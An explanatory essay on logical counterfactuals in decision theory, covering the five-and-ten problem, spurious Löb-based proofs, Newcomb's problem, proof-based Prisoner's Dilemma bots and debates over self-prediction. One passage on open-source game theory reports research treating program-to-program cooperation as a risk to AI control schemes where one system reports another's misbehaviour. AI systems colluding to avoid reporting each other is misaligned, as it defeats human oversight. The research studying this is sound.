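# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory: three ways out of the paradoxes of knowing oneself and the world

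## Why an agent that knows itself and its world cannot easily compare its actions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company, robot or computer program, should choose among possible actions. In most versions of the theory, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, assigns a value to each result, and takes the action whose result has the highest value. The first step is difficult because the agent takes only one action. The results of the others never occur, so a decision theory needs a method for working out what they would be.

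A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a fact of logic or mathematics were different. Suppose a program returns 5 on some input. "If this program returned 10 on that input, its owner would be richer" is a logical counterfactual, because a given program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Philosophers call any counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. These arise in decision theory because the agent making a decision can be a program. If it has its own code and a good description of its surroundings, it may be able to calculate which action it will take. Its other actions are then impossible, given what it knows, and asking what would follow from one of them is like asking what would follow if 2 plus 2 were 3.

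Much of the literature on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and from the online forums around it. The proposed remedies fall roughly into three groups, though few of the writers classify their own proposals this way. In the first group the agent does not fully know itself, and in the second it does not fully know the world. In the third, the agent supposes an action inside a separate model and never adds the supposition to its beliefs.

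### An agent inside the world it acts on

The difficulty is easiest to see when nothing is random. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will produce exactly one action. They ask which other actions it "could have taken", and how to construct the imaginary world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it does not do.

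In this model, the agent is a program A that takes no input and returns an action. The world is a program U that runs A at some point and returns a number, the agent's payoff. A() stands for the action that A returns, and U() for the payoff. "A knows a sentence" means only that A can use the sentence as a premise when it calculates.

A chess program, by contrast, can evaluate any legal move, because the rules of chess determine the resulting position and the program itself is not on the board. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he can look for the presses that score best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is itself a fact about that environment, and she has no function from choices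 to results. The program U is like Emmy's world. It takes no input, so an action can't be passed to it, and it returns a single number.

### The ordinary tools

People answer everyday "what if" questions with counterfactuals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock through a window and Billy ties his shoes. If Billy had not tied his shoes, Suzy would still have thrown the rock and the window would still have shattered. To judge that sentence, we imagine that Billy did not tie his shoes, keep most of the rest of the scene the same, and work out what would happen next. We do this easily, but it is hard to say exactly what we keep and what we change, and a program needs exact instructions. Logic and probability theory offer two substitutes.

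One is the material conditional, the standard "if P then Q" of formal logic. It means "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is.

The other is conditional probability. The probability of Q given P is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of P:

P(Q | P) = P(P and Q) / P(P)

A conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities. For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditional probabilities and counterfactuals can differ. A commenter under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the classic example: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is a different claim from saying that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. We accept the first claim because we know that Kennedy was shot, but most people doubt the second, which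 is about a different course of history.

Expected utility scores an action whose result is uncertain. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability if the agent takes the action. For example, an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing has an expected value of 5 dollars. What "if the agent takes the action" means is an open question, and both substitutes fail to answer it in a very simple case.

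### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill, and it cares only about money. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant give, the world and the agent are these two programs, slightly reworded here:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

A():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
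        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The programs can refer to each other's code, and A can refer to its own, through quining, a technique that gives a program access to its own text. If its search runs long enough, A takes the 5, even though it departs from the 10 only on proof that the 5 yields more, and one would expect no such proof to exist. A finds a self-fulfilling or "spurious" proof that relies on Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Such a proof is possible because of a simpler defect, which can be explained without the theorem.

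Suppose that the agent's beliefs entail that it will output 5, by whatever route. It now wants to know what the 10 would have brought. With material conditionals, it gets too many answers:

| Sentence | If A in fact outputs 5 | If A in fact outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| If A() = 5 then U() = 5 | true | true |
| If A() = 10 then U() = 10 | true | true |
| If A() = 10 then U() = 0 | true | false |
| If A() = 5 then U() = 0 | false | true |

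The two sensible sentences are true in both columns, but in each column an absurd sentence about the bill the agent doesn't take is also true. An agent that outputs 5 can correctly believe both that taking the 10 leads to 10 dollars and that taking the 10 leads to nothing, and the material conditional gives it no reason to prefer one belief to the other.

Adding the action to the agent's beliefs also fails. The agent believes A() = 5. From that it can infer the weaker sentence "A() = 5, or U() = 1,000,000". Now it adds the supposition A() = 10. Since A returns only one number, A() is not 5, so the second half of the sentence, U() = 1,000,000, must be true. The agent can derive U() = 0, or any other payoff, in the same way, because everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

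Conditional probability fails by giving no answer at all. An agent that is certain of A() = 5 assigns probability 0 to A() = 10, and probability 0 to A() = 10 together with anything else. Hence

P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) = P(A() = 10 and U() = 10) / P(A() = 10) = 0/0

which is undefined. The expected utility of taking the 10 is a sum of such terms, so it is undefined too.

An agent gets into trouble over an untaken action only when its other beliefs rule that action out. Demski discussed the example with readers under *Decision Theory*, a shorter version of the text that abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018) posted on LessWrong (abramdemski is Demski's username there). He first blamed conditionals whose "if" part is false. A commenter called TAG objected that a false supposition does no harm if it is consistent with everything else in the formal system, because the system cannot prove it false,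 and that only a contradiction causes the explosion. Demski agreed and said he had meant suppositions that are demonstrably false.

### Five premises that cannot all hold

Five assumptions produce the trouble, each of them reasonable by itself:

- The agent knows its own program, which is deterministic.
- It knows its situation, meaning everything outside the program on which the program's output depends.
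- It draws the consequences of what it knows, and does so before it chooses.
- It evaluates an option by adding "I take this option" to its beliefs, or by conditioning on it, and seeing what follows.
- It can evaluate more than one option, arriving at a definite value for each.

The program and the situation together entail one action, say taking the 5. An agent that draws the consequences therefore believes that A() = 5 and A() ≠ 10. If it evaluates the 10 by adding A() = 10 to its beliefs, the contradiction lets it prove every payoff. If it conditions on A() = 10 instead, it gets 0/0, which is undefined. Either way, it has no definite value for the 10, so it can evaluate only the option it is going to take. To avoid this, we have to drop at least one of the listed assumptions.

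Limiting an agent's self-knowledge means dropping either the assumption that it knows its program or the assumption that it works out what follows from that program. In either case, the agent does not know that A() = 5. Not knowing what follows from one's own knowledge is called logical uncertainty. Textbook Bayesian agents, which represent their beliefs as probabilities, have no logical uncertainty. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its source code should know its action.

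One way out is to drop the assumption that the agent fully knows its situation. For example, a program that takes an umbrella only when the forecast is for rain can know that rule perfectly, along with what follows from it. Until it reads the forecast, both taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are consistent with everything it knows.

Sandboxed supposition gives up the assumption that evaluating an option means adding it to one's beliefs. The agent still believes A() = 5 but explores A() = 10 in a separate model, with anything that would conflict removed. A commenter under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* gives the example of asking whether the floor would be dry if a vase had not broken. One should first delete "the vase is broken" and any facts that imply it, and only then add "the vase is not broken". The commenter admits that this replaces one problem with another,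 because someone has to decide which facts to delete, and different deletions can give different answers.

Choosing which facts to remove from a model to represent a counterfactual is usually easy when the counterfactual is about a vase, but much harder when it is about a program's output. If the modeler deletes the sentence "A() = 5" but keeps the code of A and the rules of arithmetic, "A() = 5" still follows. The modeler must also remove part of the code or part of the arithmetic, and the problem doesn't determine which part.

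One could also give up the remaining assumption and accept that an agent which knows its action has nothing left to compare. Shmi, another commenter under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, came close to this view. Shmi wrote that in the five-and-ten problem the agent would examine its own algorithm, see that it leads to taking the 10, and stop there; an agent that took the 5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov replied by asking why the agent should examine its algorithm if it could not use the result. Nesov's objection seems right. Shmi's proposal is consistent, and it may even correctly describe what a deterministic agent does. But it doesn't help someone who is writing the algorithm and wants it to take the larger bill, because an agent that examined itself and found that it takes the 5 would stop there too.

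### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Newcomb's problem is the best-known puzzle about an agent whose world contains information about its choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player is shown a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Philosophers still disagree about what the player should do.

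Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action whose expected outcome is best, conditional on taking that action. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the player makes. Given that the player takes only the closed box, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000 dollars. Given that the player takes both, it is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or 11,000 dollars. A follower of EDT therefore takes only the closed box. EDT has the 0/0 problem because it needs a positive probability for every option it compares. Soares and Fallenstein note that making the agent uncertain about how it will act partly remedies this, but they find the remedy unsatisfactory. They also raise the older complaint that EDT favours actions that are signs of good outcomes, whether or not they bring those outcomes about, which the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the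 news".

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. The boxes are already full or empty, so the agent's choice can't change the probability q that the million is there. The closed box alone is worth 1,000,000q dollars and both boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so a CDT agent takes both. Soares and Fallenstein define "effects" precisely using Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts every arrow leading into the node for the agent's choice, sets that node to the action, and follows the change forward along the remaining arrows.

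This surgery does not require the action to have a positive probability. An agent can be certain that it will take the 5, yet set its action node to 10 and calculate a payoff of 10. So CDT already drops the assumption about adding an action to one's beliefs, and it gives the right answer on the plain five-and-ten problem. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this approach works in general. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors but no single node labelled "the action", so someone has to decide where to draw the action's boundary.

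The surgery also does not change anything else in the world that depends on the same code. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so CDT has the agent defect. But the two programs cannot act differently, so both defect and get 1, when both could have had 2. Many decision theorists defend defection even here. Others favor functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that both programs compute. This requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical fact is different from what it is.

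### The objection that no real agent knows this much

One objection is that these difficulties arise only for an agent that could not exist. In a forum exchange about free will and counterfactuals, one participant claimed that there is no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, only unprincipled constructions that work badly. Another replied that there is one, and that an account is missing only for an agent that lives in a deterministic world, knows practically everything about how that world works, and cannot set knowledge aside when supposing something. The second participant argued that nobody knows that the world is deterministic, that nobody has complete knowledge or perfect insight into themselves, and that setting knowledge aside is always possible.

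This is hard to fault as a description of real agents, at least where ignorance is concerned. The point about determinism is weaker, because engineers design computers to produce predictable output even though their parts are physically noisy. A similar challenge appears in the comments on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. One commenter had called the worlds in which the agent acts otherwise logically incoherent, and another asked whether they were incoherent from an omniscient point of view or from the agent's own. The reply was that they probably weren't from the agent's own, but that logic-based agents can still become badly confused. Both points seem correct. Because of its ignorance, the agent assigns the untaken action a positive probability and so avoids dividing by zero, but the result still depends on its beliefs about the cases in which it takes that action, and those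 beliefs can be foolish.

Demski and Garrabrant answer the objection by treating the agent that knows its own action as a test case. They do not expect intelligent machines to run into trouble by deducing their own actions. Everything about the agent's world is known and it only has to pick the larger amount of money, yet it is still unclear how to state the consequences of the action it will not take. If the theory of consequences fails in this case, adding uncertainty may hide the problem without solving it.

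In a comment reposted under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Konstantin Surkov objected that humans reason about their own actions and take the 10 with no difficulty, and asked what part of this can't be formalised. Demski replied that a person who knows she will take the 10 may well have absurd ideas about the alternative. She might think, for example, that she would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because the absurd idea is about the worse bill and she takes the better one. A formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it takes the 5, and be unable to discover its mistake because its absurd predictions are about the 10.

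Humans seldom have this problem, and Ian Televan, another commenter, guessed at the reason by observing his own thinking. When he imagines choosing the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to details such as his determination to choose the better one, so he never notices the contradiction. Demski thought that many people would share this intuition. He said the remaining task is to formalise the blindness so that an agent reliably gets good results from it.

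## How a proof about oneself can justify the wrong action

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the 5 because it finds a proof that the 5 pays more, and the proof contains no mistake. Explaining how this is possible requires knowing what a formal proof is and how a proof can be about other proofs.

### Proofs about proofs

A formal system has a language, a list of axioms and some rules for deriving one sentence from others. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can do it. It can also search for proofs by generating every possible list in order and checking each one.

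Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, addition, multiplication and induction (if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number). The sentences of PA are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed that they can also express claims about formulas and proofs if each formula and proof is given a code number. "This list is a proof of P" then becomes a claim about two numbers, much like "this number divides that one". Programs have code numbers too, so a sentence of PA can express "A() = 5".

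Logicians write □P for "there is a proof of P". One of □P and P can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the classic example, from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove a sentence that means "PA cannot prove this sentence", but we can see from outside PA that the sentence is true.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, is a more general theorem. For any sentence P, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

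By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, where □P → P means "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Take P to be "0 = 1". If PA proved "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even this statement of its own reliability.

nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, has a short version of the idea: to prove that a proposition is provable, it is enough to prove it on the assumption that it is provable. That sounds like cheating, but the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose that PA proves □P → P.

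1. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
3. If L is provable, PA can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if L is provable, then P is provable.
5. We started from □P → P. So if L is provable, then P.
6. Step 5 is the sentence L itself, so we have just proved L.
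7. L is therefore provable, and by step 5, P.

Löb's theorem matters for decision theory because a program's own rule can supply the theorem's premise, □P → P. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives an example. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Let P be "the agent kills itself". The rule makes P true if P is provable, and the agent can prove this from its own code. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so it kills itself. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but the five-and-ten agent contains a less obvious version of it.

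### The agent that proves the 10 is worthless

Choosing by proof search has an attraction that Soares and Fallenstein point out: nobody has to mark the agent's decision in the model of the world, as CDT's causal graphs require. However the world contains the agent, and however many copies of it there are, some proof identifies them all and works out what follows from their output. Here is an agent of this kind for the two bills:

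```
A():
    go through all proofs up to a very great length, in some order
    for each proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y":
            if x is greater than y, return 5
            if y is greater than x, return 10      (*)
    return 10
```

The original five-and-ten agent lacks the starred line, so it ignores every proof that favours the 10. Demski and Garrabrant derive its behaviour from Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

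1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The search stops at that proof, or at an earlier one that also favours the 5. Either way, A() = 5.
3. "A() = 10" is then false, and a material conditional with a false "if" part is true. So "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true.
4. By the code of U, an output of 5 pays 5. So "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is true as well, and both halves of P hold.
5. Steps 1 to 4 only trace two short programs, and the agent's formal system can do the same. It therefore proves □P → P.
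6. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
7. The search finds a proof of P, and the agent takes the 5.

Strictly, □P should mean "P has a proof within the search limit", so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such versions exist, but they only work when the limit is large enough, which is why the search has to be long.

At steps 2 and 3, the agent makes the conditional about the 10 true by acting on its proof. Its action makes "A() = 10" false, and the conditional is true for that reason alone. The conditional's payoff of 0 has no connection with the world program, which would have paid 10. Further thought doesn't help the agent, because everything it has proved is true.

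### Which searches reach the bad proof

With the starred line restored, the agent acts on the first proof it finds about the two payoffs, so its action depends on the search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the direct proof that each bill pays its face value is very short.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) shows how fragile this is by adding a long and complicated computation to the world program, just before it pays out the 10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have committed to in advance.) A genuine proof of what the 10 pays must now follow the whole computation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it doesn't depend on what the 10 really pays, so a search that tries short proofs first may find the spurious proof first. If the long computation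 ends by paying 0, the agent may take the right bill for a spurious reason.

The main example in the post is worse. There the agent doesn't search at all, but receives a proof from a separate module, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The module looks only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Checking doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid. In a comment, Nesov attributed the danger to the module rejecting natural arguments and accepting only a spurious one, and to the agent acting on what it receives. Commenters did not settle whether someone could design a world that always makes a shortest-first searcher find the spurious proof first. A reader called gRR made several attempts, and cousin_it questioned steps in them.

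Some proof-searching agents avoid this problem. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, contrasts agents that compare actions with agents that only need a guarantee about the action they take. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it yields at least 7. To take the 5, the agent would have to prove "if A() = 5 then U() is at least 7". If it then took the 5, that sentence would be false, and a sound system proves no false sentences. So it can't take the 5 on that basis. But someone must choose the threshold, and with a threshold of 4 the agent could take either bill. Fallenstein also considers an agent with a fallback action, which it abandons only if it proves that another action is better. That agent has to compare two actions, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

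### Whether the material conditional is to blame

Step 3 of the derivation depends on reading "if" as a material conditional. In a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Chris Leong concluded that this is the entire problem. He wrote that spurious counterfactuals arise from an attempt to "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if". On this view, almost any other formalism would avoid them, so avoiding them is little reason to favor a particular formalism.

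Jessica Taylor replied that the standard theories also have trouble with the five-and-ten problem. EDT gets 0/0 when it evaluates an action that has probability zero, and CDT has to imagine something physically impossible. To show why the impossibility matters, Taylor described a demon that will destroy the universe if it sees a violation of physics. The demon never sees one, so its presence should make no difference. But a CDT agent imagines its untaken action as a violation, so it predicts that taking the action would destroy the universe. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, though he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

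Leong's diagnosis is right about the derivation above. If a "would" statement needed more than a false "if" part to be true, step 3 would fail and Löb's theorem could not be applied. But the wider pattern doesn't depend on the material conditional. An agent that wrongly expects an action to turn out badly won't take it, and so won't find out that the estimate is wrong, just as someone who wrongly believes a restaurant is terrible never eats there. With proof search, avoiding the action also makes the agent's belief about it true, at least in the material sense.

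### Taking the agent's code out of the supposition

Another repair leaves the conditional out. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* has a proposal along these lines, in which the agent numbers its decisions. For each action, it considers a copy of itself that is identical except that, at the decision with the current number, the copy takes that action immediately. It then tries to prove which copy does best. A commenter turned the idea into code, roughly as follows:

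```
f(x):
    replace the definition of A by "A() = x", and keep U
    look for a proof of a sentence "U() = y"
    return y

A(): return whichever of 5 and 10 has the larger f
```

When the agent evaluates taking the 10, it reasons from "A() = 10" and the code of U, and can prove only that U() = 10. The axioms no longer include the definition of A that would make "A() = 10" false, so neither the contradiction nor the spurious proof can arise. Another commenter agreed that this works, but observed that it once again cleanly separates the decision process from everything else.

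That barrier also stops the proofs from recognising copies and predictors of the agent, which was what made proof search attractive. Suppose the world contains a twin, a second copy of the agent's code under the name B. Replacing the definition of A leaves B unchanged, so the agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the twin, as a CDT agent would. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Dmytry suggested that an agent could first look for its own code in the description of the world and replace each instance with the symbol A(). This would handle exact copies, but a twin written in another programming language, or a predictor that reasons about the agent without running its code, is much harder to recognise.

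### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

The proof structure that misleads the five-and-ten agent can also make two programs cooperate. Suppose each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's source code. One old solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but two such programs defect against each other if they differ in any detail. If each program instead simulates the other, neither simulation finishes.

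Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. So □P → P, and by Löb's theorem P is provable. The two FairBots therefore cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them in different languages. Slepnev was the first to prove this.

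In both cases, a program proves a sentence and makes it true by acting on the proof. The FairBots' sentence describes what the two programs do, but half of the five-and-ten agent's sentence is about an action the agent never takes.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it scores one point less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. That proof often has to show that the opponent's proof search fails. PA can't prove that a search in PA fails without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes this check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues did not find a best program of this kind, and they list several obstacles to defining one. They also stress that perfectly reliable exchange of source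 code is artificial.

Research on such programs goes by the name of open-source game theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, fixed an exact proof system and gave each program a limit of k symbols on the proofs it can find. Their DupocBot, "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. CupodBot is its mirror image: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When k is large, the outcomes are these:

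| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot | both cooperate | both defect | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects | both defect |

Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, and the proof is correct because both act on it. Löb's theorem leads to good or bad results depending on which sentence the programmer tells the program to try to prove.

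Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof in their system into another proof of the same length. So the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates when it actually defects, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. The proof assistant Lean has checked this and the paper's other results, in about 159,000 lines of code mostly written by AI agents.

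Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DupocBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove, within k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds no such proof. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as a possible danger, because some methods for controlling AI systems rely on one system reporting another's misbehaviour. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which each program received only a partial signal of its opponent's identity. At one setting of the programs' caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation when it removed 48%.

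### Changing the logic

One could also block the proof of Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from a different problem, which arises in logics where □P means "the agent knows P". Most such logics have the axiom □P → P, since only truths can be known. If Löb's theorem also holds, the agent knows every sentence, including "0 = 1". This doesn't happen in PA because PA doesn't have □P → P as a general axiom.

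Löb's proof needs self-referential sentences like L and three assumptions about the agent: it knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows every theorem of the logic, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection). Ahrenbach wants to model agents that think roughly as people do, and people can understand self-referential sentences, so he keeps those and gives up positive introspection, for belief as well as knowledge. He also drops negative introspection, the assumption that an agent knows when it doesn't know something. In both of his logics, an agent believes a sentence only if it can regard it as possible that it knows the sentence. The logics differ in how strong the grounds for this must be.

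People would lose little by giving up positive introspection, and perhaps they don't fully have it anyway. It is harder to see how a proof-searching program could give it up. Any proof in PA can be checked by a calculation that PA can also carry out, so positive introspection holds for proofs in PA whether or not the designer wants it. An agent without it would need some other kind of belief. Even then, if the agent became certain by another route that it would take the 5, it could still truly believe the material conditional "if I take the 10, I get 0".

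Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A result by James Payor suggests that some of them could. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Andrew_Critch, 2023) states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then if the members cooperate whenever they can verify that provable cooperation would lead to actual cooperation, they cooperate. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the lemma's proof takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a proof that uses Löb's theorem. It doesn't use positive introspection, and Ahrenbach keeps the two rules it does use. But the lemma applies to any sentence x. If a designer made an agent take the 5 when it proved □P → P, with P as in the five-and-ten derivation, the agent would again prove P and take the smaller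 bill.

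## The first way out is not to know oneself fully

An agent that is unsure which bill it will take can suppose either action without reaching a contradiction or dividing by zero. But some reasons for being unsure prevent these problems better than others.

An agent may not know which program it is. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a program that takes the 5 or one that takes the 10, and is sure that each bill is worth its face value. Then P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the agent takes the 10. However, conditioning on taking the 10 also means conditioning on being the second program and on anything else the agent associates with that program. If it instead believes that whoever installs the second program also tends to hand out forged 10 dollar bills, it will expect the 10 to be worthless and take the 5.

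An agent may also know its program without having worked out what the program returns. The sentence A() = 5 is then like a claim about a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated. The agent needs to give such sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which the ordinary axioms of probability don't allow. It might give A() = 10 a probability of 0.01 and, if it hasn't traced the world program either, assign nearly all of that probability to cases where returning 10 yields no utility. Its expected utility for returning 10 would then be well defined but wrong.

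An agent that knows its program and reasons well may still not know its choice, because it hasn't finished choosing. If the only way to find out what a program returns is to run it to the end, the agent can't learn its decision before making it. Most people would probably describe their own deliberation this way. The five-and-ten agent, however, can use Löb's theorem to draw a conclusion from the structure of its code while its search is still running, and that conclusion ends the search.

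### The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers think that a person who is deciding what to do cannot, or should not, predict what she will do. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. The weak thesis, which Frederic Schick and others defend, is that an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all.

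Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, amends the weak thesis because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could come up heads every time. He instead requires that the agent's full beliefs leave every option open.

If the weak thesis holds, the problem with the two bills can't arise, since an agent that fully believes A() = 5 has stopped deliberating. The strong thesis has the drawback of removing P(A() = 10), the denominator in the usual definition of conditional probability, so the agent's conditional probabilities can't be ratios. Frank Ramsey accepted this in 1929. According to Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he thought one could have a degree of belief in q given p without one in p, where p is an action under consideration, "p not being an intellectual problem".

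Levi's argument for the strong thesis has four premises:

1. An agent's probability for an event is its fair betting rate, the price at which it would buy or sell a bet on the event, divided by the prize.
2. An option that the agent is certain it won't take is not available to it.
3. If someone offers the agent a bet on its own action while it deliberates, it chooses an action and a response to the bet together.
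4. Principles of rational choice must sometimes reject an available option, or they would be idle.

Suppose that someone offers the five-and-ten agent a bet that costs 9 dollars and pays 10 if it takes the 10 dollar bill. It now has four options:

| | Buys the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10 | 10 + 10 − 9 = 11 | 10 |
| Takes the 5 | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 |

The agent's best option is to take the 10 and buy the bet at any price below 10 dollars. At exactly 10 dollars, it breaks even on the bet. The agent's fair betting rate for taking the 10 is therefore 1, so it is certain to take the 10, by premise 1. The 5 is then unavailable, by premise 2, so the rule "take the larger bill" rejects nothing, which contradicts premise 4. Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not have probabilities for its options.

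In his version, Spohn challenges the betting rate itself. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on taking the 5-dollar bill. The agent gives up 5 dollars by taking the smaller bill, so the bet is worth buying if its net gain exceeds 5 dollars. A bet that costs 12 dollars and pays 18 is therefore worth buying, but one that costs 6 and pays 9 is not. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 in both, so no single ratio separates good bets from bad ones.

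Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's agent must be sure it will take the 5 once it has bet on doing so, and that this certainty violates the weak thesis. Against Levi, he points out that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that has any doubt about what it will do shouldn't pay 10 dollars for a bet that returns at most 10.

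Levi answers that such an agent doesn't control its action. It is predicting what it will do, as an onlooker might. His thesis was only about deliberating agents.

By this stage most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Rabinowicz grants that an agent has no fair betting rates for its current options, because the offer of a bet changes what it is likely to do. He infers that probabilities are not always betting rates. Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating the two. He says that an agent could have probabilities for its options without contradicting itself, but that they would be useless. Spohn agrees that they would be useless, because we choose the act we like best however probable it is.

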